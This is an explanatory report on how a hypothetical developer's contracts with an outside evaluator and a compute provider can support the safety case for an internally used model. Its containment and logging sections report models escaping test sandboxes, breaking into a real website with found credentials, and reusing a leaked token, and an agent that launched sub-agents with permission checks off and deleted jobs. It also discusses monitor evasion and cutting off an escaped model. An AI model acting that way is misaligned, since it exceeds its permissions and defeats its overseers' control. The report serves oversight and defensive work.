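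Six weeks or four months may also be too short. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack initially got only two days on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under its recommendations, they would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. Kestrin plans to use K4 for only six months, so one test at the start and another halfway through might be enough, provided Aldermoor also returns whenever Kestrin retrains the model.

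Evaluators should be free to report that they couldn't reach a conclusion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the access limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Under its agreement, Apollo can publish the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will go further and report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Kestrin should agree to a similar record and attach it to the safety case, because a list of refused requests shows readers what the evaluator couldn't examine.

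### Independence and pay

The terms on independence support the claim that the report contains what the evaluator believes. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline the money. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

This rule is necessary but easy to satisfy, because few developers would openly pay for a favourable result. The hope of another contract can influence an evaluator less obviously. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of compute, devices and office space. But OpenAI could drop the longer assessment planned for 2027. This may not affect Transluce's judgement at all, but a careful reader would want to know about it. Kestrin could reduce the pressure on Aldermoor by fixing the fee and the number of tests in advance, and by having its board, rather than the team that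 built K4, decide whether to hire Aldermoor again.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The arrangement looked to thezvi a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report from The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's findings could still be excellent, but a developer in OpenAI's position would have to disclose these ties if it cited the findings as independent evidence.

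People also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before he worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. This is normal in a small field, but someone who expects to join a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Kestrin and Aldermoor could agree that nobody who worked on the test will join Kestrin within a year.

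An evaluator may also have a stake in its own earlier work. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert control. The conflict seems mild because Apollo tested those methods rather than designing them. A conflict would be much more serious if Aldermoor had designed K4's monitors and was now testing whether K4 could evade them.

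Kestrin has a legitimate interest in who enters its offices. OpenAI, for example, reviews Transluce's staff before they start and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a developer could misuse this power to keep out a known critic, so the contract could require Kestrin to give a written reason for each refusal and let Aldermoor publish the number of people refused.

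### Containment of the test

If Aldermoor tests K4 on its own machines, a copy of K4 will run outside the cluster that Kestrin's safety case describes. Aldermoor's environment must then also be secure before Kestrin can claim that nobody can steal a copy of K4 or that K4 can't reach the internet, and the containment term supports both claims.

Several developers had test environments fail in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, and the third-party test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

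OpenAI (2026) described a very similar case on 4 August. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated network and wrongly told them that they had no internet access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into the site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. A mistake by one evaluator can therefore undermine several developers' safety cases.

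Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access so that models could download tools as a real attacker would, but didn't tell the models what they were allowed to do with it. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

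Poor containment can also make a finding less reliable. Anthropic notes that Claude's instructions said it had no internet access when it did, which may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it saw were real. Testers who wanted to learn how a model behaves in a sealed environment would instead have learned how it behaves when its instructions are false.

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

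- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
- Before the evaluation, have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because models often look for other routes when it can't.
- State in every prompt what is in and out of scope, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description of the environment.
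- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end the exercise if it goes out of scope.

For evaluations that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

Anthropic has since resumed outside cyber evaluations "with these practices in place", but doesn't say whether its partners signed them as contract terms. Without a contract, the commitments are statements of intent, and Anthropic's main remedy would be to stop supplying models to a partner that ignored them. That is a real deterrent only if Anthropic finds out. OpenAI announced a plan to review its own approach to isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, but this doesn't commit any evaluator to anything.

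Kestrin should put the practices in its contract with Aldermoor so that it can enforce them. It should also ask for the results of the configuration check before each run and keep the right to stop the test. If K4's weights never leave Kestrin's control and Aldermoor works on site, Kestrin becomes responsible for most of the containment.

### Notice of errors

After Aldermoor delivers its report, the safety case depends on the claim that Aldermoor knows of no serious fault in the test that Kestrin is unaware of. A duty to notify Kestrin of such faults supports this claim. Most of the agreement will have been carried out by then, but this duty has to last as long as Kestrin relies on the finding.

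The incidents of 2026 show how widely notice can vary when it depends on goodwill. The AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but it told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular told OpenAI about its own incident on 29 July. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox prompted Anthropic to begin the investigation that led to its July report.

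OpenAI thanked both testing partners for their cooperation, and six days may have been a reasonable time to establish the facts. But Kestrin might have 400 engineers using K4 in that time, so it would rather have an incomplete warning on the first day and decide then whether to stop. Anthropic's list of practices requires monitors to alert a human when a model goes out of scope, but sets no deadline for telling Anthropic.

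Kestrin needs Aldermoor to report any escape, unauthorised access or loss of the weights within 24 hours, and any serious fault in the test within three days. Both deadlines should run from when anyone at Aldermoor first has good reason to suspect the problem, so that a slow investigation can't delay the warning.

The contract should define a serious fault by its effect on the finding. The definition might cover any error that could change the reported rate of evasion by more than a stated amount, or that means Aldermoor tested the wrong checkpoint. Otherwise Aldermoor will either report every typo or fail to report a bug that it considers minor. If Aldermoor can't tell whether an error matters, it should let Kestrin decide, as nuclear suppliers do with their customers.

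Aldermoor may discover the fault while using the same scoring code for another developer. A strict confidentiality clause in that developer's contract might stop it from telling Kestrin. Each client's contract should therefore allow Aldermoor to warn other clients about faults in Aldermoor's tools and environments, as long as it doesn't reveal that client's secrets.

Kestrin should in turn have a duty to tell Aldermoor if it finds that it supplied the wrong checkpoint or that the monitoring records were incomplete. Either error could make Aldermoor's finding wrong, and Aldermoor can't correct its report unless someone tells it about the error.

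### Publication and redaction

Anyone judging Kestrin's safety case needs to know whether it omits anything unfavourable in Aldermoor's report. The publication terms support the claim that it doesn't.

The excerpts from its evaluator agreements that OpenAI published in 2025 gave it tight control over how evaluators could use their work. An evaluator could use its work for non-commercial research and publication if it got OpenAI's written approval first and disclosed no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. Confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI hadn't yet released to the public, the evaluator's own work based on that model, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement".

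OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such reviews. However, the excerpt on research publications doesn't limit the reasons OpenAI may refuse approval. If an evaluator working under that clause published nothing, a reader couldn't tell whether the evaluator had found nothing or OpenAI had refused permission.

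If the contract itself is confidential, the claims a safety case makes about it are also harder to verify. Kestrin wants to show that Aldermoor has promised to report errors within three days. If the terms are secret, Aldermoor can't confirm the promise to a regulator unless Kestrin permits it, and a reader has only Kestrin's word for it. Kestrin can solve this by excluding the relevant terms from the definition of confidential information.

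Some of OpenAI's restrictions had limits. One excerpt ended the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, and let a researcher publish results from a generally available version of the technology. It also allowed disclosures required by law or a court, although the evaluator had to try to limit them. That exception wouldn't clearly cover an evaluator that voluntarily took a concern to a regulator, because no law would have required it to.

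METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked under restrictive terms in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring and in the security restrictions on its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

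OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. A developer in this position could cite the evaluators to show that the flaws existed, but it would need its own evidence of the repairs and should not write that outsiders had tested the repaired system. The evaluators had also assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. Kestrin should pay Aldermoor in advance for a retest, because a developer is most likely to need one when the first test goes badly.

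The agreements of November 2026 are better in this respect. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists three grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo: technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions in Apollo's two planned reports. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI declines to attest in writing to something an employee said. Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency".

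Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This could matter a lot for a safety case about internal use, since the public report would cover only released models. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes directly to that committee.

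That seems a sensible arrangement for Kestrin to copy. Aldermoor should send its full report directly to whoever approves the safety case. The public can get a redacted version in which Aldermoor marks each redaction and explains whether it affects the conclusions. Kestrin might reasonably delay publication of an unpatched vulnerability, but the contract should set a date after which Aldermoor may publish it regardless.

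Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. A common standard should make evaluators' reports easier to compare. But an evaluator can report against AEF-1 even if its conditions didn't meet the standard, and AEF-1 binds a developer only if the contract includes it. Kestrin could agree in its contract with Aldermoor to follow AEF-1 and have Aldermoor list every departure from it in the report. Aldermoor could then enforce the standard's conditions.

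### Consent, correction and withdrawal

The next term supports the claim that Kestrin has reported Aldermoor's finding accurately. Kestrin should send Aldermoor the exact sentence it wants to use and the claim that the sentence supports, and get written approval. Aldermoor needs to see both, because a true sentence can mislead when a developer uses it to support too broad a claim. American securities law has a similar requirement for experts.

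The contract excerpts OpenAI has published let OpenAI approve what the evaluator writes, but contain no right for the evaluator to approve what OpenAI writes about the evaluator's work. OpenAI often summarizes outside tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. An evaluator that wasn't allowed to publish its own account would have no easy way to correct a misleading summary.

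For K4, Aldermoor might approve this sentence: "Between 1 and 26 March, Aldermoor ran checkpoint 212 of K4 through 2,000 coding tasks and found three attempts to evade the monitors." It might refuse "Aldermoor confirmed that K4 is safe for internal use", since it never examined the network or the building. The approval should lapse when Kestrin trains the model further or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

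Aldermoor's view may change after it consents. A duty to give notice would require Aldermoor to tell Kestrin about an error, but Kestrin could still go on citing the old result. To support the claim that Aldermoor still stands by its finding, the contract should let Aldermoor correct or withdraw the finding. Kestrin should then have to remove the citation within a set time and tell everyone who received the safety case.

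If every publication needs the developer's approval, the developer could block a correction. Kestrin and Aldermoor can avoid this by agreeing in advance on the wording of a short notice: "Aldermoor no longer stands by its finding of 26 March on K4." The notice would reveal no trade secrets, and Aldermoor could send it to the people judging the case without asking Kestrin.

Kestrin may worry that Aldermoor could withdraw a finding without good reason, or to gain leverage in a dispute about fees. The contract can limit withdrawal to stated grounds, such as a fault in the test, false or incomplete information from Kestrin, or misuse of the finding. Aldermoor should have to give its reasons, but the parties should argue about them only after the withdrawal has taken effect. Withdrawal should be immediate because a week's wait for K4 is easier to recover from than an escape.

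The evaluator must also be free to give no finding, as Apollo did when it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. Kestrin should pay the full fee in that case too.

### When a developer should not cite the finding

Kestrin shouldn't present a result as Aldermoor's finding unless the agreement, or a later letter from Aldermoor, establishes that:

- the finding applies to a named checkpoint, tested under listed conditions;
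- Aldermoor's pay didn't depend on the result;
- Aldermoor may tell whoever judges the case what it couldn't test and what Kestrin withheld or redacted;
- Aldermoor has approved the sentence that cites it.

If the safety case would fail without the finding and Kestrin can't rerun the test, Kestrin also needs a binding agreement that Aldermoor will report serious faults and may withdraw the finding. Containment is a condition for starting the test.

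Government institutes will often refuse the binding terms, but a developer can still ask an institute to check the wording by email.

If Aldermoor won't agree to the terms, Kestrin can still use weaker wording and adopt the conclusion as its own, as companies may in securities filings: "Kestrin concludes from its own tests that K4 rarely tries to evade its monitors."

If its contract with Aldermoor allows, Kestrin could also mention the old report as background: "Aldermoor tested an earlier checkpoint. It has not reviewed this safety case and has no duty to report errors in its test." This statement is accurate but would reassure few readers. Kestrin could use the report to explain why it chose certain tests of its own, but it would need other evidence to support its claim about K4's behaviour.

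## Agreeing terms with a compute provider

Aldermoor's work is mostly finished when it delivers its report, but Brackwater's lasts as long as K4 runs, and four of Kestrin's five claims depend on it. So far Brackwater has promised only its ordinary service, on terms it wrote for customers who run websites and payrolls. To support the four claims, Kestrin needs eight things from it:

| Need | Term to ask for |
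|---|---|
| Isolation of the weights | No route from the cluster to the internet, and two engineers to approve any change to the outer network |
| Limits on staff access | No copying of K4, a short list of people who can reach the machines, and access records that Kestrin can read |
| Physical security | Locked cages, escorted visitors, and destruction of failed disks on site |
| Logs | Storage that Brackwater's administrators can't alter, kept for a year after the contract ends |
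| Notice of incidents | A warning within two hours of anyone at Brackwater suspecting an open route, an intrusion or a missing disk |
| Control of subcontractors | The same duties for the landlord and anyone else who can reach the machines |
| Continued service for monitoring | Brackwater never switches off the monitors while K4 is running |
| Help in stopping K4 | Staff on call who can cut K4's machines off within 15 minutes of a verified request |

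Kestrin could enforce all of these as contract terms. A regulator or a member of the public normally couldn't.

Kestrin can usually stop K4 itself, but the last item covers cases where it can't. A model that got hold of an administrator's password might lock Kestrin out of its own controls, and Brackwater could still cut the power or the network. The two companies should rehearse this, because the commitment can't support a claim if nobody answers the phone on a Sunday.

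Brackwater's logs matter most when Kestrin's own monitoring has a gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes such a gap at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster, and it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the company's monitoring didn't cover those agents. A provider's records of which machines started, stopped and exchanged data would give investigators a second source, although they wouldn't show what the agent was trying to do.

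### What standard cloud terms offer

The large cloud providers publish broadly similar standard terms, but most of the contracts they negotiate with frontier developers are not public. Announcements of these deals give the price or the amount of electricity and rarely mention staff access or notice. A developer may have negotiated much better terms than the published ones, but anyone judging its safety case should ask to see the clauses.

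Providers start from a principle they call shared responsibility. In Amazon's version, Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that isolates customers from one another, while customers secure their own accounts, settings and data. For most customers, an open route to the internet is therefore their own configuration mistake. In Kestrin's case, however, Brackwater's engineers configure the outer network, so the contract has to state which company is responsible for each part of it.

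In its standard agreement, Amazon promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. Kestrin could enforce a similar clause against Brackwater. But "necessary to provide the service" could cover a lot of maintenance work, so Kestrin would want a list of the jobs that justify access.

Standard notice terms are weaker. They typically require the provider to tell customers without undue delay about a breach that has exposed their data, and some cover only personal data. Like the EU's notice rules, they probably wouldn't cover a security gap that nobody has exploited yet.

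If the service fails, the usual remedy is a credit against future bills. Amazon's standard terms for rented machines give a 10% credit when availability in a region drops below 99.99% in a month, rising to 100% when it drops below 95%. If the machines running Kestrin's monitors were unavailable for an hour, or about 0.14% of a month, Kestrin would get a 10% credit on similar terms, even if K4 had run unmonitored throughout.

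Providers also keep the right to suspend customers. Amazon can do so immediately upon giving notice if a customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability, or if the customer hasn't paid. This right can make the public safer, since a provider should be able to cut off a model that is attacking other people's systems. The risk for Kestrin is a partial suspension, in which a billing dispute shuts down the account that pays for the monitors while K4 keeps running in another. Kestrin should put K4 and the monitors in the same account, and also build K4 to stop when the monitors do.

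Someone also has to compare the contract with the safety case before anyone signs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company's Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Kestrin's head of safety could review contracts for consistency with the safety case.

### Why damages don't make a claim true

Standard terms usually cap the provider's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Suppose Kestrin pays Brackwater $100 million a year, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and somebody steals K4 from the server hall and uses it to cause $5 billion of damage. The most Kestrin can recover is:

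$100 million ÷ $5 billion = 2% of the loss

The remaining $4.9 billion falls on Kestrin or on the people harmed, most of whom have no contract with either company.

Even a contract without a cap wouldn't support the claim that nobody can steal a copy of K4, because the thief would still have the model even if Brackwater paid the full $5 billion. Damages can help a safety case only indirectly, by giving Brackwater a reason to be careful, and the cap makes that reason much weaker. If the chance of such a theft is 1% a year, the expected harm is $50 million a year, but Brackwater's expected liability is at most $1 million. A provider that considered only its liability would spend no more than $1 million a year to prevent the theft.

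Kestrin could negotiate a higher cap for stolen weights. A cap of five years' fees would raise the recoverable share to 10%. But it would probably do better to use its bargaining power to get rights it can exercise before any harm occurs, such as the rights to inspect the site, receive early warnings and have K4's machines cut off.

### Terms that EU law requires banks to obtain

Banks have had a similar problem with cloud providers, and the EU has dealt with it by prescribing what their contracts must contain. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 lists the terms they must have in their contracts with technology suppliers, with extra terms when the service supports a critical or important function. The ones most useful to Kestrin concern audit, notice and exit:

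- **Audit.** The bank, a third party it appoints and its regulator all have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the provider. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another way to give the same assurance.
- **Notice.** The provider must report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed level. It must also help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price fixed in advance.
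- **Exit.** The provider must keep the service running for an adequate transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank must also be able to get its data back if the provider becomes insolvent or the contract ends.

The contract must also specify where the provider will process data and whether it may subcontract a critical service. Financial regulators can act against a bank whose contracts lack these terms, and the bank can enforce the terms against the provider.

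Kestrin isn't a financial firm, so Article 30 gives it no rights. But the large cloud providers already offer contract addenda to help financial customers comply, which suggests that their lawyers can accept audits and long notice periods. Kestrin could start by asking Brackwater for whatever terms it gives banks. It could then appoint Aldermoor, or a firm that knows more about buildings, as the third party that inspects the server hall.

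Kestrin would have to change two of the terms. Article 30 is mainly about keeping services running, and a route to the internet doesn't stop the cluster from working, so Brackwater might not have to report it. Kestrin should define reportable events by their effect on the claims in its safety case. Its exit terms should cover the return of its logs and proof that Brackwater has deleted the weights, rather than a long transition period.

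Article 30 does little about restraint, since an auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to catch a technician copying a disk.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

A public argument about Anthropic's security policy centred on this problem. The policy set an "ASL-3 Security Standard" (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To meet it, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy's list of these attackers included criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and internal employees.

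Anthropic also didn't claim to be protected against states that specifically targeted it, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources. On 14 May 2025, it changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" too, meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Before that, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

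The one sentence that dealt with cloud providers required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even "in a third-party partner's environment that may have a different set of safeguards". It didn't require the partner to promise anything.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably violating this policy. His argument went roughly as follows:

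1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and could have the access records changed.
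4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. So Anthropic isn't highly protected against an attacker that its policy covers.

He complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised in its policy, though he didn't think the company was being particularly reckless. On the fourth step, he pointed to Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which sets out what data centres would need to do to resist physical attacks, and most of it isn't standard practice.

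Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all the company's deployment environments, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered very briefly that the May footnote addressed the concern.

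Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the footnote put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them, and cited a US government definition. Habryka and the people he had consulted thought it meant Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the policy's scope, when readers would have expected 50 to 100.

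Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the footnote referred to the systems that process them. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. On this narrower reading, the policy covers attacks by a cloud technician who can touch the machines but isn't authorised to open the weights. Karnofsky said he believed Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but that the decision wasn't his and he didn't know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

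Another participant defended the providers. Amazon designed its Nitro machines so that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' data, and NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps. Amazon has also put a version of this claim in its service terms, where customers can enforce it. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections in the past.

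Habryka was right that the policy was unclear. Two well-informed people at Anthropic relied on a footnote whose wording one of them couldn't explain. But Habryka didn't establish that Anthropic had broken the policy, because he had to infer its security arrangements from a list of cloud regions. Clinton and Karnofsky didn't settle that question either, since they gave assurances but no evidence that an outsider could check. Nobody has publicly resolved which of the providers' staff count as insiders, or whether the protections would stop the rest. The providers took no part in the exchange, so it produced no commitments from them.

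### What Anthropic has said since

Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had updated it three times by the end of May. Its published summaries of those updates mention neither cloud partners nor the meaning of "insider". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the rewritten policy recommends that the whole industry protect weights against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The policy refers to Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

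Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached that level. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published with the new policy, keeps sophisticated insiders out of scope and still defines them by their access to systems that process the weights. It says defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeated this for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

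The February report lists ten notable security controls. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that thieves would need longer to copy several terabytes of weights and would be easier to notice. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them. These controls are good protection against a hacker who has stolen an employee's password, but they would do much less against a technician with physical access to the hardware. The list includes no undertaking from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although Anthropic offers its main models through all three.

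By August, Anthropic was more open about differences between its partners. According to ai.rud.is's summary of that month's report, weight theft is getting harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers "at uneven security maturity". The report again leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope and says that no frontier developer can yet stop them. It also attaches caveats to six of the ten controls but redacts them, so the public can't tell which six are weaker than they look.

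An outside reviewer who could read the partners' contracts could report, without exposing any secrets, whether the protections cover the partners' staff. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external reviews of the Risk Reports.

Kestrin can avoid the ambiguity by not using the word "insider". It should split "Nobody can carry off a copy of K4" into a separate claim for each group that might try: Kestrin's engineers, Brackwater's technicians, Brackwater's executives, the landlord's guards and outside thieves. If Kestrin has no evidence about the executives, it should list the claim about them as an assumption, so that readers can object to it.

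### Replacing part of the promise with hardware

Kestrin would need fewer promises from Brackwater's staff if those staff couldn't read K4. Confidential computing aims to prevent such access. The chip keeps a program's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area called an enclave, which even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Hardware attestation lets a remote user check that the enclave is running the right software before trusting it with anything secret.

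Google DeepMind tried this on a different problem in August 2026, when it tested one of its Gemini Flash Lite models on confidential questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot, which Google ran with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. In most outside tests, either the evaluator shows its questions to the developer, which might then train on them, or the developer gives the evaluator its weights. In the pilot, the evaluator couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

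The pilot used Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product. A double-blind test on a system of this kind generally works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test, and each records its digital fingerprint.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. A machine loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware measures what it has loaded.
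4. The hardware signs a report of these measurements, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. Each side, or a service it trusts, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the agreed fingerprint.
6. If they match, each side releases its key to that enclave only. If someone has changed the program, the fingerprint differs and the keys stay where they are.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions, runs the test, and outputs only the results the two sides agreed to share.

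Isaac and colleagues note that contracts and no-logging rules had previously kept evaluators' questions secret. An evaluator had to trust that the developer was following those rules, whereas attestation gives it something to check before handing over the questions.

Kestrin could use the same method with Brackwater. It would keep the key to K4's weights and release it only to an enclave running software that Kestrin had approved. If Brackwater's technicians copied the disks, they would get only encrypted data. If the approved software included the monitors, K4 also couldn't start without them, which would help support the claim that the monitors run whenever K4 does.

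Kestrin would still have to trust several things, starting with the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they monitored the connection between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for a machine that offers no protection. Intel and AMD, whose chips were affected, consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to stop.

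Attestation therefore doesn't remove the need for physical security, but it shrinks the problem, because an attacker now has to open a machine and attach equipment to it, and can't just log in or pull out a disk. Kestrin needs Brackwater's promise about the few people who can open the machines, backed by cameras and seals. Kestrin should also ask Brackwater to install chip makers' security updates promptly, and should refuse to release the key to any machine that lacks them.

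Attestation can't keep a service running, since Brackwater can still turn off the power. It also doesn't cover anything outside the enclave. K4's machine can produce a perfect report while the outer network has an open route, and the approved software may contain a bug that lets K4 use that route.

The pilot also had a weakness that wouldn't affect Kestrin. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the software that protected the evaluators' questions. An evaluator that relies on Google's own service to check the attestation report is partly trusting Google's claim that it can't read the questions. The evaluator could reduce this problem by having someone else check the chip maker's signature, or by running the test on another company's cloud. In either case, the cloud's owner could still carry out a physical attack.

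### Providers that are also investors or rivals

Brackwater only rents out machines, but frontier developers often rent from companies with far more at stake. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing capacity, have agreed to invest in it, and build their own models.

A compute provider that has invested in the developer has good reason to protect the weights, because its stake would lose value if they leaked. For the same reason, it might want to keep a leak quiet, particularly before the developer raises money or sells shares. It may also hesitate to stop a workload that both brings in compute fees and adds to the value of its stake. Kestrin's contract with such a provider should require incident notices to go to an independent recipient, such as Aldermoor or a regulator, at the same time as to Kestrin. The safety case should disclose the investment,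 as it would for an evaluator.

A rival has a motive to look at the weights. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of stealing them, and about a 6% chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic answered that the theft would be a serious crime, and that getting caught would hurt the company far more than the theft could help it. Habryka pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

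These percentages are one person's guesses. The critic seems right that deliberate theft by a company is unlikely, but his argument is weaker for a single employee who expects a better job for bringing over a competitor's secrets. A rival could also learn a good deal about how the developer trains its models without accessing the weights, using clues such as a training run's length, its power use and the traffic between its machines.

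If the compute provider competes with the developer, the contract should keep the staff who run the rented cluster apart from those who build the provider's own models. It should also let the provider use operating data only to run the service. The provider may be tempted to serve its own models first when machines are scarce, so the developer should reserve enough capacity for its monitors.

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside compute provider to contract with. Two Google subsidiaries could sign a contract about Gemini, but the parent company controls both and could waive any breach. A safety case for such a model has to treat the data centre as one of the developer's own safeguards and support claims about it with test results, access records and outside inspections. If readers want a promise that somebody else can enforce, the developer would have to make it to a regulator.

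## Recording the reliance in the safety case

Suppose Kestrin gets most of what it asked for. Aldermoor tests checkpoint 212 of K4 and agrees to report serious faults in its test, and Brackwater accepts the terms on isolation, access and notice. Kestrin still has to write all this into the safety case so that someone who took no part in the negotiations can check it. If Kestrin writes only that K4 runs "in a secure environment, independently tested", a reviewer can't tell who promised what or how anyone would notice a failure.

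### Writing a dependency that a reviewer can test

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week examining it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) call the case unusually explicit about its argument, but they still had to guess at some basic facts. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers wrote their own definition. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails.

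They recommend giving reviewers a description of the system and its surroundings, the period for which the case is valid, and the behaviour that would invalidate it. Kestrin should do the same on a smaller scale for each dependency. The sentence should name what it is about and the period it covers, and it should be possible to say what observation would prove it false.

The claim "Brackwater provides secure, isolated hosting" fails this test because Brackwater could defend it against almost any evidence. A claim that passes is "From 1 April to 30 September, no network route leads from K4's cluster to the internet", which a single successful probe would refute. Kestrin should record Brackwater's promise to keep the network closed in a separate sentence.

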